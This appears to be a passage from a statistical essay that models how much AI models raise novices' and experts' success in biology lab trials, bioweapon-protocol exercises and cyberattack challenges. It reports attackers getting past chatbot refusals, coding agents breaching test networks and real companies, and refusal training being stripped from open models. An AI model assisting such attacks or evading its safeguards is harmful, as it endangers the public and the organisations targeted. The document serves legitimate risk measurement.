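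Hong and colleagues use this model to estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical new, similar task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate for the core sequence is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although fewer people completed it with AI than without. This estimate is above 1 because the model draws on results from the individual tasks, most of which favoured the AI group. Both intervals include 1, which means no effect, but their upper ends make a very large average effect unlikely for these users and AI models.

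The data support giving each participant their own skill, θ. Versions of the model that did so predicted left-out results much better than versions without θ, by about 54 units on the logarithmic scale that Riedl and Weidmann also used. Some of that advantage comes from people who left early and so failed everything afterwards, but it is still 36 units among those who attended nearly every session.

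Unlike a full joint response model, this model assumes that a person's skill counts equally with and without AI, so it has no interaction between skill and AI access and no separate collaborative skill, κ. Adding κ wouldn't help much here, because each participant worked in only one condition and nobody's solo results can be compared with their results with AI. IRT also normally assumes that tasks are independent given skill, but participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, which links the two results for reasons other than skill.

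### Why a trial of novices can't show the slope

Hong and colleagues tested whether the AI's benefit varied with the user, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They found no clear sign that the benefit depended on biology experience, nonverbal reasoning or earlier use of LLMs.

The test for an effect of biology experience had little chance of finding one because participants' experience varied so little. Eligible participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and they averaged about 5 points on the 30-point scale, with a standard deviation also close to 5. Within this narrow range, one extra standard deviation of experience multiplied the odds of success by only 1.02.

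The result puts only loose limits on how much the AI would help or hinder experts. The AI's odds ratio for cell culture was 1.79 on average, and Hong and colleagues estimate that each extra standard deviation of experience multiplies it by 0.68, with an interval of 0.34 to 1.36. An expert with 25 points would be more than four standard deviations above the average participant. If the trend continued in a straight line that far, the AI could multiply the expert's odds of success by anything from 0.016 to almost 7.

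Nonverbal reasoning is a more useful stand-in for solo skill in this trial because it did predict success. A one-standard-deviation increase multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by 1.95 without AI and by 1.84 with it. These estimates suggest that AI barely changed the value of this ability, whereas Riedl and Weidmann found that it halved the value of solo skill on quiz questions. Halving the effect on the log-odds scale would make the odds ratio with AI about 0.72 times the one without it. The observed figure is 0.94, but its interval runs from 0.39 to 2.27, so the trial is consistent with both halving and no change.

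The trial has no good measure of κ either. People who used the AI more or uploaded more images didn't clearly do better at cell culture. Heavy use could equally be a sign of skill or of being stuck.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which only ten people, all without laboratory experience, attempted a standard procedure for making bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The odds ratio is 6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Staff also gave hints to anyone who got stuck. After a second attempt, the reported totals are four of five with AI and three of five without, although the paper's counts for the group without AI add up to two.

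The pilot is more useful for showing how AI advice fails in the lab. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Does laboratory work need both a plan and good hands?

The "both needed" rule could explain why gains were large on computer tasks and small in the laboratory. Suppose 74% of the internet group had a sound plan for growing cells, and 75% of people with a sound plan carried it out successfully. The overall success rate would then be 55%, as observed. Now suppose the AI multiplies the odds of a sound plan by 4.16, as on the computer tasks, but does not improve execution. The share with a sound plan rises to 92% and the success rate to 69%, also as observed. A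 gain of 1.43 log-odds in planning therefore produces a gain of only 0.58 log-odds in overall success.

This calculation shows the two trials are compatible, but it doesn't test the rule, because the split between planning and execution was chosen to match the result. Testing the rule requires evidence about where people failed.

Some of that evidence fits. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached every step except the last one in molecular cloning. (The 16 of 17 steps mentioned earlier leave out RNA quantification.) This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are cumulative, so a person who never starts a task counts against their group at every later step. A model that allows for this puts the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

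In two tasks, the lead shrank or vanished near the end. Hong and colleagues had set an intermediate milestone for each task, and the published rates imply these counts:

| Task | Reached milestone: internet, AI | Then succeeded: internet, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49, 58 | 42 (86%), 53 (91%) |
| Molecular cloning | 18, 22 | 14 (78%), 12 (55%) |
| RNA quantification | 7, 14 | 5 (71%), 8 (57%) |

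More people reached the milestones in cloning and RNA quantification with AI, but a smaller share of those who did went on to finish. One would expect this if AI helped people begin a task but didn't help with the hardest practical steps. It would also happen if the extra people who reached the milestones were less able than the rest. The numbers are also small enough for chance to explain the pattern. In cell culture, the AI group stayed ahead to the end.

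Participants' ratings also suggest that text is a limited guide to manual work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that video may convey skills such as sterile technique better than text. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models could not use images to diagnose what had gone wrong in their work.

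Molecular cloning is a problem for the simplest version of the rule, in which AI improves people's plans and their hands-on skill limits them, because the AI apparently didn't improve the plan much for this task. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

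The success rates alone don't show which rule is right. The five results are consistent with AI multiplying the odds of success by about 1.4 on every task, as the additive rule implies for a constant b. They are equally consistent with a constant risk ratio of about 1.1, which "both needed" implies if AI improves planning by the same proportion on every task. "Both needed" is still more plausible for laboratory work because of how the tasks are built. The distinction matters for forecasts because only "both needed" limits how far better planning can raise a novice's success rate.

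### Trials with more skilled users

Developers have run several trials with trained biologists, all on written plans or protocols. Across all the biology trials, most participants either used models without the usual safeguards or had little trouble with the safeguards, so the results describe how much the models can help people when safeguards don't hinder them.

An early trial came closest to the design needed to estimate an interaction between AI and skill, because it included people at two skill levels, both with and without AI. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students with at least one university biology course answered five questions about stages in creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, while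 the other half had only the internet.

The experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. On two of the five tasks, the students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts without it.

Experts gained 0.63 points more from AI than students did. This could mean that skill amplifies the benefit of AI, or the difference could come from the model they used, because OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

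The scoring may also have favoured experts. Anyone who missed an early step received no credit for more advanced ones. If experts were less likely to miss the basics, more of the AI's help with later steps would have counted towards their scores. The marking scheme therefore imposes the "both needed" rule, which can make the same amount of help look larger for skilled users.

Anthropic's earlier trials had even fewer people. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one with groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon with or without Claude. Zhang and colleagues note that such trials found notable uplift for novices and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

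More recent trials moved to PhD-level biologists. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists without experience in weapons or biodefence to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The share of checks passed can serve as a rough success rate:

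| Group | Size | Average critical failures | Checks passed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 of 18 | 69% | 0.79 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 of 18 | 63% | 0.55 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 of 18 | 76% | 1.16 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 of 18 | 78% | 1.25 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six biologists with only the internet. This shows that some skilled users gain from AI on a written task, which neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues could test. But no novices did the same task, so the result doesn't show whether skilled users gain more or less than novices would.

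The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, where biologists with the model made about as many critical errors as the model alone. Their training apparently added nothing to what the AI could do on this task. A handoff would produce this result, which counts against the additive prediction for experts on the pathogen test. But with 12 people and five AI runs, the comparison could easily have missed a modest contribution from the biologists. The agent also had more tools than the human participants, which may have hidden such a contribution.

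Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is 0.61 log-odds, which is a first, shaky indication of how b for skilled users changes with a better model. People with the older Opus 4.5 did better than people with Opus 4.6, perhaps because they had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours of working time. A difference of one critical failure between groups may therefore reflect the conditions or chance more than the models.

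No participant wrote a protocol free of critical failures. If the 18 checks were equally hard and independent, a protocol with a 76% chance of passing each one would pass them all less than 1% of the time. Errors probably cluster in particular protocols, which would make the true chance higher, but the chance of a fully sound plan can still be very low after a large gain in log-odds per check. For a task this hard, planning can remain the bottleneck even for trained biologists with an AI.

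In separate tests of Mythos Preview, specialists said that it helped most where the user knew least. This seems to support a negative interaction, in which AI benefits less skilled people more. But one specialist pointed out that people have more trouble spotting mistakes outside their own field, so the help may look better there than it is.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, contains evidence for both a positive and a negative interaction. Anthropic paired each of six PhD-level biologists with an expert in using LLMs and asked the pairs to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the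 specialists' advantage.

If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take both of the top two places by chance one time in five. So the result is evidence against a large advantage for specialists, but it doesn't show that none remained. No team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how large the advantage was to begin with. Anthropic's graders estimated that the 16 hours of work in the exercise would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, but there was no control group to check this against.

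In this pairing, the biologist supplied most of the solo skill, θ, and the LLM expert supplied most of the collaborative skill, κ. A generalist working alone with the same LLM might have done worse. This suggests that a group of attackers could make up for low κ by recruiting one person who is good with AI, which a statistical model of individual users would not capture.

On chemistry, the same system card reports that the model performed at a level "commensurate with the user's scientific expertise", and that users with more expertise and better prompts got more out of it. That suggests a positive interaction, but it only compares AI users with each other. The card reports that non-experts with the model did significantly better than non-experts with only the internet, but gives no matching comparison for experts.

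Anthropic has since run further human evaluations for Claude Mythos 5.1. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company's conclusion about risk depended mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts probed the model for dangerous abilities. Such exercises can reveal where a model goes wrong, but they provide a value for b only if comparable people attempt the same task without the model.

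### Which terms each trial can fill in

Together, the trials inform most parts of the model, but on different tasks and with different users:

| Trial | Terms it informs | What prevents it from going further |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | b for novices on written and coding tasks; the value of expertise without AI; model ability η on the same questions | No experts with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | b for novices and difficulty d on five laboratory tasks; the spread of θ among novices | Nobody with much experience; nobody observed in both conditions |
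| Los Alamos pilot | At most, the direction of b in the laboratory | Ten participants, some of whom had help from staff |
| OpenAI, 2024 | In principle, the interaction between skill and AI | The two tiers used different versions of GPT-4 |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | b for PhD-level biologists on a written protocol; how their results change with the model | No novices; very small groups |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | The value of specialist knowledge to a team that already has AI and a skilled user of it | No teams without AI; six teams |

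The gap can't be filled by taking b for novices from one row and b for experts from another, because each trial has its own scale. A log-odds of 1 on Anthropic's 18 checks and a log-odds of 1 on the pathogen test refer to different tasks of unknown relative difficulty, so the difference between the two estimates would mix the effect of expertise with the effect of the task. IRT can place separate groups on one scale only if they share some tasks or some people. The Virology Capabilities Test comes closest to a shared task, since novices with and without AI, experts without AI and several generations of models have all taken it. Testing experts with AI on the same questions would allow the first direct estimate of the interaction on that test.

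## Fitting the cyber trials

Unlike most of the biology trials, one cybersecurity trial had novices and more skilled users attempt the same tasks, with and without AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the trial from RAND to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level.

### A trial with two tiers of skill

Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people. Half could use chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The participants included novices and a "technical" tier, some of whose members had a background in cybersecurity. They worked on three attack chains, each a series of questions that together make up a complete attack on a practice system.

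The completion rate for the easiest chain rose by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

RAND's summary gives these gains without the completion rates behind them, so they can't be converted to log-odds. The missing rates matter a lot. The table shows two invented sets of rates that both produce gains of 18 and 5 points:

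| Ease of the chain for technical users | Novices, without → with AI | Technical users, without → with AI | Gains in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 20% → 38% | 91% → 96% | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Moderately hard | 20% → 38% | 60% → 65% | 0.9 and 0.2 |

In the first row, the AI adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, as the additive rule assumes. In the second row, it adds four times as much for novices.

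Knowing the rates would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the 157 people split evenly between two tiers and two groups, and all of them attempted the easiest chain, each of the four cells would hold about 39 people. With the rates in the second row, the 95% interval for the novices' gain would run from about −2 to 38 points. The difference between the two tiers' gains, 13 points, would have an interval from about −16 to 42 points.

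Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. A model of success alone omits speed, which can determine who succeeds under a time limit. Someone who needs 12 hours without AI would run out of time in an eight-hour session, but would finish in about five and a half hours at 2.2 times the speed. The comparison covers only people who finished. If AI allowed some slow workers to finish who would otherwise have failed, their long times would make the AI group look slower, and the true speed-up would be larger than the measured one.

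The chatbots also had their usual safeguards. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. In this trial, the AI's contribution, b, therefore reflects the extra effort of getting past refusals, whereas safeguards played little part in most of the biology trials.

### Onboarding and persistence

The novices' uplift was largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They suggest that the AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on, instead of helping equally with every step.

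A single b for the whole chain can't represent this pattern. One remedy is to give each step its own b. Suppose a chain has four questions, and novices without AI answer the first correctly 40% of the time and each later one 80% of the time once they reach it. They finish the chain 0.4 × 0.8³ ≈ 20% of the time. If AI raises their success on the first question to 76% and changes nothing else, they finish 39% of the time. The gain is 1.56 log-odds on the first question and zero on the other three, but an analyst who saw only the completion rates would estimate a gain of 0.9 log-odds for the chain.

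The other remedy is to model persistence separately:

P(solves a step) = P(keeps trying) × P(solves it, given that they keep trying)

Suppose half of the novices give up on the first question, and 80% of those who keep trying solve it. The solve rate is again 40%. If only 5% give up when they have AI, the rate rises to 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%, as before, even though the AI has made nobody better at solving the question.

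The two versions lead to different forecasts. Under the persistence version, a criminal who would never have given up solves the first question 80% of the time with or without AI, so the AI adds nothing. If the AI adds skill, it helps that criminal too. Persistence could matter more for casual attackers, who may give up sooner at home than volunteers do in a supervised session. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because of AI.

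Early gains can also arise for other reasons. If almost everyone fails the later questions, this floor effect could hide any benefit from AI there. And if AI helps less able people get past the first question, the AI group will be less able on average at the second. This problem also affects the milestone counts from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

There is a little direct evidence that AI makes it easier to start hacking. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a computer science student who had never tried hacking exercises through almost a year of using an AI agent framework. They conclude that the AI lowered the entry barrier by providing an overview, structure and guidance. But the student was one of the two authors and had about six years of experience operating computer systems, so the study is weak evidence that AI helps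 true novices start.

How people persist also matters. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 volunteers who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university. One participant with no background in any of the contest's subjects kept asking the AI to explain things, used the answers to give it new tasks, and solved several challenges. Others repeatedly asked the AI to solve the whole challenge, which worked only 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novice users' requests overall. People probably resort to this on harder challenges, which would explain part of the difference.

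### The same challenges with a coding agent

In June 2026, RAND published a retest of the challenges, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

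With 2025 chatbots, novices and technical users both had success rates near zero on the harder chains. With the agent, someone can hand off the task with a simple prompt and succeed roughly as often as the agent does on its own. A technical user can't do much better, because if the agent succeeds 95% of the time, even perfect skill adds only 5 percentage points. The slope, which is the effect of user skill on the chance of success, therefore falls towards zero on these tasks.

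The slope is much harder to estimate precisely on the log-odds scale. A rise in the success rate from 95% to 99% is a large effect, 1.65 log-odds, but measuring it would take hundreds of attempts. The retest supports leaving user skill out when forecasting success on these challenges, but not the claim that skill has no effect in log-odds.

The 95% is an illustration and should also be treated with caution. Six successes in six runs, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%. This uncertainty matters less because capturing a flag confirms success and another run costs little. At 61% per run, three independent runs would succeed at least once 94% of the time.

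The retest also had no novice users. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, though they acknowledge that some people may find installing it daunting. One model also built on progress another model had already made on a target, so that solve took less time and cost less than it would have on an untouched system.

Even with these reservations, a curve fitted to the chatbot results would have made poor predictions. If novices with a chatbot finished a hard chain 2% of the time, raising that to 95% would require a gain of 6.8 log-odds, multiplying the odds by more than 900. The largest gain in the biology trials was 2.86 log-odds, on one coding task.

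### Adding the mode of use

The interaction rule can accommodate this if the AI's contribution depends on how people use it. Let M be 0 for a chatbot and 1 for an agent:

log-odds = θ − d + (b + b_M × M) + (c + c_M × M) × θ

Here b_M is the extra help from an agent, and c_M is the change in how much the user's own skill counts. When c + c_M = −1, the terms in θ cancel and the equation describes a handoff.

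The next table uses invented values: a novice with θ = −2, a technical user with θ = 0, a hard chain with d = 4, and a chatbot with b = 2 and c = −0.5. The agent has b_M = 5 and c_M = −0.5. The third row shows the forecast of someone who expects better models to add 1 log-odds but overlooks the switch from chatbots to agents.

| | Novice | Technical user |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| With a chatbot | 5% | 12% |
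| Forecast without a term for mode | 12% | 27% |
| With an agent | 95% | 95% |

The forecast is far too low for both users and wrongly predicts that the technical user will remain more than twice as likely to succeed as the other.

RAND's two studies can't provide a value for b_M, because the models improved at the same time as the mode changed. The chatbots dated from August 2025 or earlier, and Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That month, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Length here means the time a human expert takes to do the task. At that pace, the tasks would be about 2.4 times as long after six months, so better models could account for some of the jump.

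Tang and colleagues come closer to separating the two, because people and agents used the same three Claude models on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent, running on Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. Claude Code with the same model would have come third.

That suggests mode has a large effect at a fixed level of model ability. But the comparison is imperfect, because the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and only 41 of the 95 competitors took part in the study, so the human scoreboard isn't limited to people using the assistant.

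The chat logs help explain why people added so little. Participants typically ran the AI's suggested commands and reported the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. In effect, they relayed text between the AI and the computer, and they often left out context the AI needed. An agent can run the commands and read the output itself, so it loses less information.

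But b_M varies with the model. When the researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5 with the much weaker Haiku 3.5, the best agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100. On strong models, agents that could install tools and run any command did much better than those restricted to a fixed set of tools, while on Haiku 3.5 they all did poorly. A fuller version of the equation would therefore let b_M grow with model ability, η, and distinguish between kinds of agent.

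The earlier experiment by Balepur and colleagues with student programmers is consistent with this pattern, but a ceiling effect may partly explain the lack of a slope there, as it may in RAND's retest.

### What competitions add

Competitions offer far larger samples than trials, but the participants choose whether to use AI. The largest comparison comes from a company that sells cybersecurity training. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* covers a 72-hour contest in November 2025 in which 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams worked without AI. The published rates allow a conversion to log-odds:

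| | Human-only teams | Teams with AI | Percentage points | Risk ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one challenge | 46% | 73% | +26 | 1.6 | 1.13 |
| "Very easy" challenges | 19.1% | 42.6% | +24 | 2.2 | 1.15 |
| "Easy" challenges | 5.9% | 20.1% | +14 | 3.4 | 1.39 |

These differences can't be read as values of b, because teams that entered with an agent may already have been more skilled or more motivated. They illustrate the earlier point about measures. From very easy to easy challenges, the AI teams' advantage shrinks in percentage points and grows as a risk ratio, while the log-odds change only slightly.

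Hack The Box reports that the average risk ratio peaks at 3.9 on medium challenges and drops to 3.0 on hard ones. A constant difference of 1.39 log-odds can explain the rise, because the risk ratio then climbs towards 4 as success becomes rarer. It can't explain the drop, and the AI teams failed completely on three challenges, so their advantage probably shrank on the hardest ones.

The company also reports that the risk ratio falls from 3.2 across all teams to 1.7 among the top 5%, and concludes that AI adds less capability for elite teams. But the additive rule also predicts such a fall, because an odds ratio of 4 gives a risk ratio of 3.2 for teams that solve 8% of challenges without AI and 1.7 for teams that solve 46%. Hack The Box also ranked the teams by their results in this same contest, so the top 5% of each group aren't necessarily people of equal solo skill. The sample is small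 too, since the top 5% of 120 teams is only six teams.

In the contest, teams with AI solved challenges 1.4 times as fast overall but 4.1 times as fast in the top 5%, whereas in RAND's trial the novices sped up more. Both comparisons include only people who succeeded, and RAND's result wasn't statistically significant, so both are weak evidence about how speed depends on skill.

Tang and colleagues tried to separate knowledge of hacking from experience with AI, roughly θ and κ. They report that 64% of participants with little hacking expertise but a lot of AI expertise reached middling or high scores, while 85% of those with neither solved at most one challenge. The 64% conflicts with the study's own table of participants, which implies that the first group had only three people, and no share of three people comes to 64%. If the figures were consistent, this would be a striking result for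 collaborative skill.

The measure of AI expertise is also a problem, because participants reported how many security challenges they had solved with AI, which partly measures their security experience. Among users with the assistant, those with more of this expertise succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less, a gap of about 1.5 log-odds. Some of that gap is presumably due to differences in θ.

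Safeguards seem to hinder unskilled users most. In the logs, novice AI users accounted for 91% of the refusals, although they made up only about half of the participants. One was refused after bluntly asking for a target's social security number. If refusals mainly stop unskilled users, they make κ more valuable to an attacker who uses a chatbot.

### Where an attacker's skill may still count

The systems in RAND's challenges didn't respond to attacks. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such exercises are close to saturation and that evaluations now need active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks.

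Later models have solved much harder problems than RAND's challenges without human help. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted route in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

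The network had automated protection on its computers, but no human or AI was responding to the intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. These runs are evidence about model ability, η, but they don't provide estimates of b or the slope for user skill, because AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Zorz notes that AISI thinks a person steering the agent could improve the results, in which case the user's skill could still matter.

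It might matter for avoiding detection, for example. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every simulated network attack and every task in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but at only 52% of evasion tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 51% on evasion, so that ability hardly improved between the two models. Neither model succeeded against fully hardened targets.

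If a real attack requires both breaking in and staying hidden, the "both needed" rule applies. Suppose the agent always breaks in and stays hidden 52% of the time. A novice who leaves everything to it would then succeed 52% of the time. If an expert's guidance raised the chance of staying hidden to 80%, the expert would succeed 80% of the time, and the slope for user skill would reappear. The 52% comes from separate test tasks and isn't the chance of going unnoticed in a real company, so this example only illustrates how skill could matter again against a defended target.

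Attackers who will accept any victim can also make up for a lack of skill by trying many targets. An attacker with a 1% chance against each company has a 99% chance of getting into at least one of 500, if the attempts are independent. A cheap agent that can make that many attempts may therefore be worth more to such an attacker than expertise. This doesn't help someone who needs to get into one particular company.

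A real case shows that an unskilled attacker can succeed in roughly this way. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that OALABS researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server the attacker had used. The attacker often gave the agent only vague instructions, left it to work out the rest, and easily got past most of its safeguards. We can't calculate a success rate from the 14 breaches without knowing how many companies the attacker tried. Cases like this also come to light only when an attacker leaves evidence behind.

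Anthropic has data on a broader group of attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely harm. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the score calculated without it, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in that score.

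That fits a shallow slope for θ, but the score measures risk as Anthropic judges it, and an attacker can score highly without succeeding. Claude also graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, so skilled people who write short prompts may look like novices.

The same analysis found no clear difference in risk between people who used the chat interface, the programming interface or the coding agent. Attackers chose their own interface, and a skilled one may need an agent less, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the importance of mode. The score also doesn't measure success, so the finding can't show how switching from a chatbot to an agent would change the same person's results.

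Guru and colleagues think that orchestration now separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Their main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The campaign used 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used, but its operators had built a system in which Claude Code carried out many stages of the attack by itself. People set the strategy and directed the final removal of data. In the model's terms, the operators' advantage was closer to κ than to θ, although building such a system presumably took considerable technical skill too.

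That advantage may not last if ready-made agents come to do the same work from a simple prompt. Withdrawing access won't reliably prevent this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Users who run such a model privately can often remove its refusal training, so skill at getting around refusals would matter much less.

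## What data would pin the model down

A bigger sample makes an estimate of a parameter more precise only if the parameter is what statisticians call "identified", meaning that enough data of the same kind would determine its value. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a task with an AI and 40% succeed. In the additive model, their log-odds of −0.41 equal θ − d + b, but the data don't show how much of that sum comes from the novices' ability (θ), the task's difficulty (d) or the AI (b). So b is not identified, and testing another 1,000 novices with AI wouldn't change that. Adding a group of novices who attempt the task without AI would identify b.

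### Five groups on the same tasks

With two tiers of skill, researchers need results from five groups on a common set of tasks:

| Group | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|
| Novices alone | How much the AI adds for novices |
| Novices with AI | How much of the AI's ability novices can put to use |
| Experts alone | What expertise is worth without AI, and how much AI adds for experts |
| Experts with AI | Whether the AI adds more for experts or for novices |
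| AI alone | Whether users add anything to the AI's own answer, and how to carry the estimates over to a new model |

Zhang and colleagues had four of the five, and other trials have fewer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either a pre-release version of the Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. It concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. But every participant used one of the two models, so there were no unaided novices to measure uplift against. The trial could at most have shown a difference between the models, and it was too small for that. The result wasn't statistically significant, and the sample included a large outlier.

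Five groups made up of different people would identify the average for each tier, but not how solo skill (θ) relates to collaborative skill (κ). Estimating that relationship requires the same people to work both alone and with an AI. The order then matters, because people may improve with practice or get tired. Riedl and Weidmann checked this with participants who answered a second round of questions alone before they got the AI, and found a slight decline, which suggests fatigue. The problem is worse in laboratory work, because someone who has learned from an AI how to keep cells alive still knows how after the AI is gone. Randomising the order and never repeating a task would help, though some learning would still carry over between similar tasks.

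### Tasks that the AI can do alone

The choice of tasks also limits what a trial can show about users. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, study tests of how well employees work with an AI. A candidate who can't do the human part of a task can still paste it into the AI and send back the reply. Each task therefore has an "AI floor", f, which is the success rate of the best strategy that takes almost no effort or skill:

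P(success) = f + (1 − f) × F(θ)

The probability that the person can do the human part is f(θ). The formula is the same as for "either suffices", with f(θ) in place of the AI's success rate.

A higher floor makes a task's result less informative about the user. For a user with a 50% chance of managing the human part, a task with floor f provides (1 − f)/(1 + f) times the information it would provide with no floor. A test therefore needs three times as many tasks for the same precision when the floor is 50%, and 39 times as many when it is 95%. RAND's cyber challenges are now nearly useless for measuring differences between users who have a coding agent.

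A trial made up only of tasks that the AI fails would instead exaggerate the value of skill, because real attackers can hand off everything the AI can do. Researchers therefore need both tasks that the AI can do and tasks that it fails.

Researchers can estimate the floor before recruiting participants by running the AI alone. Five failures in five runs show with 95% confidence only that the floor is below 45%, and getting that bound below 10% takes 29 straight failures. Peh and colleagues add that plain copying may not be the best low-effort strategy, since a user could also paste the task in pieces or relay each new message. Rewording a task can also change the floor, even if people find both versions equally hard.

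### Several models per user

Each user should work with more than one AI model. Riedl and Weidmann give the equation for user i working with model m on task j:

log-odds = κᵢ + κₘ + δᵢₘ − (dⱼ + γⱼ)

The new term, δᵢₘ, is the match between user i and model m. It can't be separated from κᵢ when each person uses only one model, as in their data.

Coding agents are a useful parallel because each combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) split the ability of 166 agent runs on a software benchmark into parts for the model, the scaffold and the match between them. Across all runs, the shares were 53%, 38% and 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so for most runs the method's prior assumptions determined the split. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped properly,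 the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%.

The match between AI model and scaffold had a small but real effect. A purely additive statistical model was rejected on that benchmark and a second one, but adding the separate effects of the AI model and the scaffold still predicted new combinations well. The average error was 4 to 7 percentage points when both had appeared in other runs, and about 11 points when only one had. Forecasting how a known type of user will do with a new AI model is closer to the second case, although running the new model alone on the tasks should reduce the error.

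Bulut also simulated leaderboards to see what improves such predictions. Testing a larger share of the possible combinations helped, but adding tasks helped little. If the same is true of people, it's better to have each user work with three models on a few tasks each than with one model on many.

### Anchor tasks

Separate trials can share a scale if they share some tasks, much as Epoch AI's index links benchmarks through the models they have in common.

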